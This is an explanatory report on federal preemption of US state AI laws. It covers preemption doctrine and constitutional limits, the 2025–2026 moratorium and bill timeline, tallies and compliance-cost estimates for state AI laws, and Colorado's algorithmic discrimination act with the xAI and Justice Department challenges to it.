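# Federal Preemption of State AI Laws and the Pace of AI Safety Rules

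## What preemption is and how it could speed up or slow down AI rules

Federal preemption is when federal law overrides state law. It has become one of the main disputes in American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because the states have passed most of the country's binding AI rules and Congress has passed very few. Industry groups, members of Congress and the White House want one national standard to replace what they call a patchwork of differing state rules that one company must follow at once. Opponents fear that Congress will override the state rules and put little or nothing in their place.

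In a hypothetical case, a state passes a safety law for developers of frontier models, meaning large general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and report serious incidents. One developer asks Congress for a national rule. Even before Congress votes, the state's legislators may drop the audit requirement to avoid a fight, or delay the law's start date until Congress decides. Other states may copy the law while they still can. Congress may write the same duties into a federal act, replace them with weaker or stronger ones, or remove them without replacing them. Whether safety rules arrive sooner or later than they otherwise would depends on which of these happens.

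### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's law provides. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress by attorneys at its research service, distinguish one express form of preemption and two implied ones:

- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services".
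- Field preemption: federal regulation fills an area so thoroughly that courts infer no room for state law. Federal rules on the registration of noncitizens shut out even state rules that match them.
- Conflict preemption: nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change their labels, so a state could not hold them liable for failing to add a warning.

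Most AI proposals would use express preemption, since Congress has passed no broad AI statute from which a court could infer preemption. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, has nonetheless tried to use conflict preemption, which is an implied kind. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the agency proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

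The effect of express preemption depends heavily on the statute's wording. Several federal statutes bar state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In a 2012 case about California slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court read that phrase to bar state rules that went beyond the federal ones, even though the slaughterhouses could have obeyed both. State rules that match the federal ones can survive. If a federal AI act used the phrase and required only a safety plan, the invented state would probably lose its audit and keep its own duty to publish. Other wording displaces fewer state rules. The federal railroad safety statute displaces them only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, and the Court has held that a federal rule does so only if it substantially subsumes the subject.

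Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety. Adkins and colleagues find that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that lower courts disagree about whether it still holds when a statute has an express preemption clause. An ambiguous preemption clause in a federal AI law could therefore leave a state law in doubt, and perhaps unenforced, for years while judges work out what Congress meant.

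### Ceilings, floors, sunsets and exceptions

Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules, adds protection in states with no law, and leaves stronger state rules in place. Companies that want uniformity prefer a ceiling, because under a floor they may still face different extra duties in every state.

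Someone has to decide which laws are better. The federal statute on real estate settlements gives that job to an agency, which may not declare a state law inconsistent with the statute if it finds that the state law protects consumers more. The comparison may be harder with AI. A state rule that requires a yearly audit and a federal rule that requires faster incident reports protect people in different ways, and it is not obvious which protects them more.

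A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. A sunset is an end date, which Congress can attach to the preemption alone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that does this. If Congress fails to act again before the sunset, the states get their powers back. Without a sunset, a deadlock in Congress leaves the federal ceiling in place even when it is outdated.

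Preemption also varies in breadth. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recommends one-to-one preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws only on the subjects it covers. For example, a federal act on whistleblowers and transparency at frontier developers would displace state laws on those two subjects but not state rules for self-driving cars.

Most proposals include a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the statute leaves in place. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes it, the June 2026 House draft spared state laws "of general applicability" and laws on what happens after deployment. The second exception depends on the distinction between a developer, which builds an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it on people or offers it to them. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to the same draft. That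 act also has savings clauses.

A savings clause does not always protect state-law claims from preemption. The federal car safety statute provides that complying with federal standards does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt an injury claim against a carmaker, but then held that the statute impliedly preempted the claim.

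The exception for generally applicable laws has a different weakness, which is that nobody can yet say with confidence which laws it would save. Supporters of preemption often cite it to reassure the states. A generally applicable law covers AI without singling it out, as laws on fraud or negligence do. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, would likely fail that test because it targets AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but legislators plainly passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at copying voices. LawAI, in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, expects extensive litigation over such cases, with different courts reaching different answers.

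### Two constitutional limits

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. In the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not make the betting a federal crime. The Court held that ordering a state not to legislate intrudes on it as much as ordering it to legislate. Under the Court's reading, a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The airline statute is phrased as a command to the states, but it meets this test because in substance it gives airlines a right to set fares and routes free of state rules.

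In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue that Congress cannot ban state AI laws without supplying rules of its own, because they read *Murphy* to require a federal scheme that regulates the companies involved. *Algorithmic Supremacy*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, also evaluates a blanket moratorium under *Murphy* and stresses that the Court treats ordering states to pass laws the same as ordering them not to.

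Riggs argues instead, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, that Congress can give everyone a right not to be subject to state AI laws, and that *Murphy* requires no more than that. Riggs adds that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause on the ground that the accompanying federal scheme was too thin. The most difficult objection applies to a moratorium that covers only new laws. If California already bans AI-written student essays and Montana tries to follow, the moratorium blocks Montana's ban but leaves California's in force, so no American gains a right to do anything in particular. Riggs answers that the airline statute also targets a kind of law rather than a kind of conduct.

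Riggs seems to have the better argument about the wording of the opinion, but concedes that historical practice points the other way and considers a bare moratorium bad policy. No court has ruled on such a moratorium for AI. The answer matters for timing because, if Fu and Phillips-Robins are right, Congress has to write at least some federal rule before it can stop the states. Riggs's reading would let Congress stop the states first and write the rule later, if at all.

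The other limit restrains the states even when Congress has done nothing. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against business from elsewhere. They also infer that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce with laws that are neutral on their face, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) explains. Courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* to decide whether a neutral law's burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit.

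The test is hard for challengers to meet, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) shows. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs. Because the state imports almost all of its pork, most of the cost fell on out-of-state farms. The producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce outside the state. The Court refused, observing that virtually all state laws have effects outside the state, and urged "extreme caution" in striking such laws down. Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that a majority of the justices still reaffirmed the balancing test.

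An AI developer that sues over a state safety law therefore has an argument, though not a strong one. It can point out that a farm may raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, whereas a developer trains one very expensive model for everyone. But a safety law normally binds developers inside the state as well as outside it. A court would also have to weigh compliance costs against a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, which is no easier than weighing them against the treatment of pigs. A plurality in *Ross* thought Congress was the proper body to deal with one state setting standards for the nation, and the companies have taken the issue to Congress.

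### What counts as faster

The pace of rulemaking has at least four measures: how long a legislature takes to enact a rule, how much longer the rule takes to come into effect, how strong its requirements are, and whether anyone enforces them. News coverage tends to follow only enactment, which is the least informative measure because a state can enact a law early, then postpone it and weaken it before any company has to comply.

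Effective dates alone are not enough to judge which of two rules is better. In a hypothetical example, a weak rule takes effect in January 2027 and prevents one serious AI incident a year, while a strong rule takes effect in January 2029 and prevents five a year. By the end of 2028, the weak rule has prevented two incidents and the strong rule none. Their totals are equal by the middle of 2029, and by the end of 2031 the strong rule has prevented fifteen incidents and the weak rule five.

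Small changes in the assumptions can change this result. If the one incident that matters comes in 2028, only the weak rule could have stopped it. If the agency in charge of the strong rule has no staff, the rule may prevent nothing. The result also depends on the form of preemption. A state can still add the strong rule in 2029 if the weak rule is a federal floor, but if it is a federal ceiling, only Congress can add the strong rule.

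The pace of AI rulemaking is easier to measure than its causes, because nobody can observe the laws that states or Congress would have passed without the threat of preemption. Colorado, for example, rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 while a Justice Department lawsuit was pending, which suggests that federal pressure played a role. But before the suit, the governor had voiced reservations about the act, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025. Sponsors' stated reasons, the order of events and comparisons with states under less pressure provide some evidence of preemption's effect, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

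### Five routes from preemption to pace

The prospect of preemption first affects state legislatures. A legislator who expects Congress to override a bill may not bother to write it, or may hurry to pass it before Congress acts. State laws also put pressure on Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that federal action is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. If so, a credible promise to block state laws could slow federal rules by removing industry's reason to accept them.

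Presidents can pressure states without a statute. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some money under BEAD, the federal broadband grant program, from states with "onerous" AI laws. Such an order doesn't repeal any state law, but it makes passing or keeping one riskier for states.

The task force or companies can also sue to block a state law. A judge can suspend the law while the case runs, so even a challenge that fails can delay the law by a year or more.

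Preemption could also affect the pace of AI rules through bargaining in Congress. Bullock calculated in November 2025 that preemption by ordinary legislation needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so its supporters would have to offer something in return. Such a bargain is the most plausible way for preemption to bring safety rules sooner. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Bargaining can also cause delay if each side holds back the part the other wants.

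The last way preemption could slow AI rules arises only after state laws have been preempted. Federal officials then have to write the detailed rules, pay for enforcement and keep the rules up to date. If they fall behind, a federal ceiling prevents states from stepping in.

State and federal moves have alternated since 2024. Hung (2026) calls the Senate's removal of the ten-year moratorium in July 2025 a clear rejection of the idea, yet it was back within five months: Law360, in *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, reports that House Republicans tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill late that year. The main dates are these:

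| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in AI systems that help decide on jobs, loans or housing | Fu and Phillips-Robins |
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Bullock |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 | Hung; Bullock |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | LawAI |
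| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Broadband Breakfast |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Broadband Breakfast |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 act with a law based on notices | Broadband Breakfast |
| 4 June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft proposes three years of preemption | Roll Call |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Baeza Garcia |
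| 19 November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of that bill, calls for floor preemption | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2026 | No federal statute yet preempts state AI laws; a Democratic House takes over in January | Broadband Breakfast |

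## How far state AI laws conflict and what that costs

Supporters of preemption complain that differing state laws waste companies' money and that a few large states end up governing all the others. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, make both complaints in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*.

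### The economic case for one rule

The complaint about cost starts from how companies build and sell AI models. A developer pays a very large sum once, for research and data centers, then serves much the same model in every state at little extra cost per customer. Fu and Phillips-Robins think universal preemption is probably unnecessary for now, but they agree that this makes model development a national market and that uniform rules would probably suit it. They see less need for uniformity in uses of AI such as evaluating mortgage applications, where states have more experience and can usefully try different approaches.

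Differing rules also multiply fixed costs. A lawyer takes about as long to read a new statute for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Suppose five states each pass a law that costs any company $50,000 to follow. The $250,000 total is 0.025 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion and 12.5 percent for one that takes in $2 million. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) goes further, arguing that large companies can treat differing laws as a cost of doing business while startups cannot enter the market at all. Virginia's governor cited the burden on small firms without legal departments as a reason for vetoing an AI bill, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

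Engine, an advocacy group for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. It considers this the central problem, rather than any single rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made the same point on December 1, 2026. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, summarizes its view that varying definitions, duties and enforcement standards raise costs and leave companies unsure of the law.

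### How many laws there are

Most state AI bills never become law, and the organizations that count them disagree about what an AI bill is. Frazier and Thierer refer to more than 1,000 bills. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, cited 1,200 and complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions" (quoted in Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies).

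MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, uses a very broad definition of AI legislation. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the final 2025 totals. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts AI laws only after enactment. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026), lists data center laws separately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI.

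Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a broad tally of state AI bills by the National Conference of State Legislatures. The conference's separate count of private-sector bills rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

| Period | Source | What the figure includes | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
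|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 634 | 99 |
| 2024 | New York University, in Fu and Phillips-Robins | Laws relating directly to AI | no figure | 107, in 41 states |
| 2025 | MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025 | Babwah Brennen | AI laws, without 37 data center laws | no figure | 159, in 46 states |
| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development or deployment | 210, in 42 states | 20, including bills awaiting signature |
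| 2026, to March 20 | Free State Foundation | Bills related to AI | over 800, in 44 states and D.C. | no figure |
| 2026, to July 1 | Babwah Brennen | AI laws, without 28 data center laws | no figure | 109, in 29 states |
| 2026 sessions | Engine | Bills related to AI | more than 1,500, in 45 states | no figure |

The total for 2026 laws will rise because, as of July 1, California had not yet enacted an AI law that year and Illinois had not yet enacted its frontier safety law.

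Few of these laws regulate AI companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins sort the 107 laws from 2024 by subject. Twenty-two states banned AI-made child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research programs. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant duties for developers.

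MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 144 became law. Of those laws, 27 impose no duties on anyone, 22 bind only public bodies, and 67 deal with deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. The remaining 28, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, place specific duties on private developers or deployers.

Most of the 28 are narrow. MultiState listed the laws in November 2025, when there were 26, and considered only five of them broad. The others include a Nebraska law on how health insurers' reviewers use algorithms to deny care, and a Nevada law that bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision on cutting service in an emergency. California passed eight of the 26.

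Counts over several years give similar results. Hayden finds that 33 of 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 regulate developers or deployers, and that 12 states passed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts 27 laws in 14 states for the same years. What counts as a regulation is partly a matter of judgment, since MultiState's list for 2025 alone spans 13 states, but no one who has separated regulations from milder laws finds more than a few dozen. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the figure of 1,000 bills is accurate but that the vast majority of them don't merit concern.

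Even a few laws can burden companies heavily. Colorado's 2024 act alone covered housing, employment, health care and education. The counts of statutes also omit agency regulations, such as California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and city laws, such as New York City's on hiring software. Even the deepfake laws impose some duties on companies. Texas, for example, requires AI apps and websites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

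States are also adding more AI laws. By July 2026, they had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots that year and at least six restricting health insurers' use of AI. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes most state AI laws as not very substantive, but finds that legislatures focus more on the substantive ones each session.

### Rules that duplicate, differ or contradict

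The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core duties, although Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. A developer can write most of its safety plan once and use it in all three states, so the extra cost is mainly for additional filings and for lawyers to check the wording against each statute. The three states also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

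Other laws differ, but companies can obey them all. Utah allows mental health chatbots if the supplier discloses that they are not human, protects users' data and labels advertisements. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI communicate with clients therapeutically. A company can therefore sell a therapy chatbot in Utah but has to keep it out of Illinois, so it loses that market and has to know where its users are.

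Companion chatbot laws are easier to reconcile. California and New York both require a protocol for users who mention self-harm, and California also requires operators to remind minors every three hours to take a break, so one chatbot can satisfy both states. Complying across states may get harder. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills and warns of growing fragmentation. Babwah Brennen finds that Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong age verification.

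State laws would truly contradict each other if, for example, one state ordered chatbot companies to keep minors' conversations for three years and another ordered them to delete the conversations after thirty days. Even then, a company that could sort its users by state could obey both. The contradiction would be unavoidable only if it concerned something a company does once for the whole country. For example, one state might require developers to train their models to refuse certain questions, while another banned any developer that did so from doing business there.

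No one has documented two enacted state AI laws that a company cannot both obey. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing in September 2025, called the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized". Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* describes state bills as "often contradictory and even impossible to comply with", but most state bills never become law. The trade association's December 2026 announcement doesn't include an example of two contradictory laws either. Industry groups have strong reasons to publicize such an example and plenty of lawyers to find one, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that contradictions are rare or don't exist. The economic case for preemption therefore depends on how much it costs to comply with state laws that duplicate or differ from one another.

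### Where the cost figures come from

Most published figures are forecasts, and several of the best known come from Europe or from privacy law. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small software companies, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22 percent of the cost of building an AI system "subject to regulation". A Fortune article describes the figure as a 17 percent overhead on AI systems in general and attributes it to "industry estimates". The App Association concedes, in a comment published by S&P Global, that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

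Another commonly cited figure is $16,000 a year in compliance costs for a small business in California. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, use it to warn that a local coffee shop owner will hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The figure covers privacy and cybersecurity duties as well as AI. The state estimates the first-year cost of these regulations at roughly $3.4 billion, of which cybersecurity audits account for $2.0 billion and the rules on automated decisions for about a quarter. The same analysis estimates that California's privacy act covers 52,326 businesses, which suggests that it applies to few coffee shops. Frazier and Thierer's figure of $6,000 or more in legal fees also comes from privacy compliance, and is what a startup may pay for a simple change to its privacy policy.

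Few figures exist for what companies have actually paid to comply. Fortune cites PerceptIn, which budgeted $10,000 for compliance, faced a cost of $344,000 per deployment and later went out of business. PerceptIn made self-driving vehicles, so its costs are little guide to those of laws on chatbots or hiring software. The Chamber also reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local laws. That figure measures worry, not actual costs, and the worry may come from the campaign for preemption.

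### One estimate with its inputs changed

California's official estimate is more useful because its inputs are public. The state commissioned it from economists at a Berkeley consulting firm and California State University. Rinehart (2025) examines it in detail in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute.

One of the regulations requires a business to write a risk assessment when its use of personal data seriously threatens privacy, as some automated decisions do. After talking to people in industry, the economists assumed 120 hours of work in the first year. They priced each hour at $56.40, the simple average of wages for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which gives $6,768 per business. They did not know how many businesses the rule would reach, so they calculated the total cost for a quarter, half and all of the 52,326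 businesses and averaged the three results to get $207 million.

Rinehart objects to the averaging and to the wage. Small firms may have to hire consultants, at around $148 an hour. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. The table combines some of these inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Hours | Hourly rate | Businesses | Cost per business | First-year total |
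|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures, a quarter of businesses | 120 | $56.40 | 13,082 | $6,768 | $89 million |
| All businesses | 120 | $56.40 | 52,326 | $6,768 | $354 million |
| All businesses, consultants' rate | 120 | $148 | 52,326 | $17,760 | $929 million |
| All businesses, highest chatbot estimate | 580 | $56.40 | 52,326 | $32,712 | $1.7 billion |
| All three changes | 580 | $148 | 52,326 | $85,840 | $4.5 billion |

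The last total is about fifty times the first, though both are for the same rule. Nobody timed businesses doing the work. Rinehart prefers the estimate in the second row, which assumes full coverage and official wages, but he calls all the estimates "heroic".

Rinehart's ten-year totals also appear to contain an arithmetic error. The article uses the official numbers to put the cost of the risk assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion. Those numbers are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to between $450 million and $700 million over ten years at Rinehart's discount rate of 2 percent. The ten-year totals for the automated decision rule are about ten times too high as well.

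Official estimates can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The cost of the patchwork depends on how much extra work each additional state requires, so it can't be calculated from the cost of California's rule alone, even if that cost is known exactly. Suppose that ten states adopt the rule and that a company spends $6,768 to comply in the first. If the other nine accept the same document, the added cost is almost nothing. If each requires its own version, and a new version takes 30 percent of the original work, the added cost is $18,274. If each requires a new assessment, it is $60,912. A federal rule with the same content would save the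 company only this added cost. A moratorium would also save the first $6,768, because it would remove the duty, along with whatever protection the duty gave people.

The Chamber confuses these two kinds of saving in its largest figures. Crenshaw and Richards report a model in which Colorado's 2024 act applies nationwide. In that model, if the act lowered productivity by 1 percent, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. Because the model assumes the same law everywhere, these losses are the cost of strict regulation, not of inconsistency between state laws.

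The 1 percent figure is itself a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that expects the act to cost Colorado $7 billion in output. That is hard to reconcile with the projected national loss, which is less than eight times as large even though the national economy is roughly fifty times the size of Colorado's. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can check either forecast against actual results.

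### Following the strictest state

A company can avoid much of the cost of differing laws by following the strictest one everywhere, because it then trains its staff once and offers one product. Opponents of preemption can point to this when they argue that companies do not need a separate compliance program for each state.

Supporters of preemption answer that this lets one state set national policy. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that California and New York should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. According to StateScoop, Frazier argued at the same hearing that states may govern only within their own borders. Someone in Ohio who dislikes a California rule can't vote against the legislators who wrote it. A company could in principle leave the California market, but few will give up the world's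 fourth-largest economy.

This political complaint undercuts the economic one. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face something close to a single standard, and the patchwork costs them little. But the more opponents of preemption rely on nationwide compliance to show that the patchwork costs little, the more they concede that California is making national policy. New York gave both sides evidence in March 2026, when it amended its frontier law to match California's more closely. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect". The amendment leaves developers with fewer differences to manage and gives California more influence.

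There may also be no single strictest state, since duties such as audits and faster incident reports are hard to rank. A company that wants one national practice then has to meet every state's requirements, a combination that no legislature voted for. A federal standard could be better than this combination, even for people who like each state's rule separately.

Whether a state's AI rule affects people in other states depends on what it regulates. Developers offer much the same model in every state, so a duty that applies to the model affects users nationwide. Rules about how AI is used usually affect only the state that passes them. For example, Maryland can stop health insurers from denying care based on an algorithm alone without changing anything for patients in Ohio. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz accepts this distinction in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* and suggests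 that states regulate harmful uses within their borders and leave out-of-state model development alone.

Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress should override an outlier state only if its rule is substantively flawed and likely to become the national standard in practice. In September 2025 they found no state that met this test. Colorado's act was open to reasonable criticism, but other states had not copied it.

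State rules on model development can also spread safety measures quickly because their effects reach beyond the state. When California makes a developer publish a safety plan, people in Texas can read it the same day, even if neither Texas nor Congress has acted. The effects of a badly designed rule would spread just as fast, which is a reason for Congress to write its own rule on model development, but doesn't justify displacing Maryland's law on health insurers.

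## Algorithmic discrimination laws in Colorado, Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

The duties in Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination never came into force. Legislators in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut wrote similar bills, but none became law in its original form. The prospect of federal preemption may have contributed, but the people involved also gave other reasons, including cost, faulty drafting and objections to this kind of rule.

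### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of AI and disfavors people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included "impact", the act could cover discrimination that nobody intended. For example, an employer's software might have no data on job applicants' sex but still rank mothers lower because it marks down anyone with a gap in employment.

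The duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists eight areas where decisions count as consequential: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

Developers and deployers both owed consumers reasonable care against foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the act also set specific duties. A company that met them gained a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the state could try to rebut. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out these duties:

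- A developer had to give deployers a statement about the system and the documents they needed for an impact assessment. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general and to deployers within 90 days of learning of them.
- A deployer had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. It had to notify people when the system played a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human if technically feasible. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

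Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) filed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

### A common text that only one state enacted

The act grew out of an effort to give the states uniform rules without waiting for Congress. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces it to a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers, organized by the Future of Privacy Forum. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that two legislators behind the effort, Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and Connecticut state senator James Maroney, wrote identical bills as a framework for other states or the federal government. If enough legislatures had passed the same text,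 a company could have used much the same impact assessment in each state.

The plan failed in the spring of 2024. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced he would veto Maroney's bill. Rodriguez could drop his bill or let Colorado go first, without Connecticut. He went ahead, although Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead.

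Supporters of preemption can fairly say that a single governor could break up a voluntary plan, but parts of the industry also opposed the common text. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that some technology companies and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Polis to reject the bill. These opponents presumably disliked the duties as well, since a company that objected only to inconsistent rules would have had good reason to support identical bills.

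### Polis's appeal to Congress and the 2025 delay

Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, with a letter objecting to it. He complained that the act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", in a passage that Richards quotes in an article for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He also objected to a state passing such a law. He wanted the federal government to take over this work and "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators", as quoted in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*.

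Polis signed the act even though he wanted a federal rule. He asked industry to help improve the text before it took effect, then scheduled for February 1, 2026. Four weeks later, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, announced they would revise the act. Colorado businesses had complained that its definition of AI was too broad and its disclosure duties too expensive. BSA (2024), a software trade association, proposed line-by-line changes in December 2024.

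In May 2025, Polis and Weiser, joined by a U.S. senator, two U.S. representatives and Denver's mayor, asked the legislature to postpone the act until January 2027. Republicans in Congress proposed their moratorium on state AI laws the same month, and Polis backed it, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. He then called a special session for August, where legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026, but did not change the act's duties. A later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) attributes the delay to businesses' concerns about complexity and readiness.

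Polis wanted a federal rule, but the timing of the delay suggests legislators were not waiting for one. He signed it on August 28, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from its bill. By then, Congress was less likely to override the act than in June. Weiser wanted changes because he thought the act itself was flawed. That month he called it "really problematic" and said it needed fixing.

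### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

On April 9, 2026, less than twelve weeks before the new start date, xAI sued Weiser to stop him from enforcing the act. xAI mainly argues that the act violates the First Amendment because the output of its chatbot, Grok, is the company's own speech. The act exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado was therefore forcing it to alter Grok to fit the state's views on racial justice.

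The argument doesn't fit the act well, because the act was about decisions on matters like jobs and loans, not chatbot answers on history or politics. But Grok is a general-purpose model, and xAI points out that recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it to process documents.

The company also argues that key terms were too vague, that the act denied equal protection, and that it regulated conduct outside Colorado because it applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. The last claim looks weak after the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

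The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls it the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The department argues that a company liable for unequal outcomes will adjust its system by race and sex until the outcomes match, so the state is compelling discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that this argument attacks disparate-impact liability, which holds companies liable for unequal results without proof of intent.

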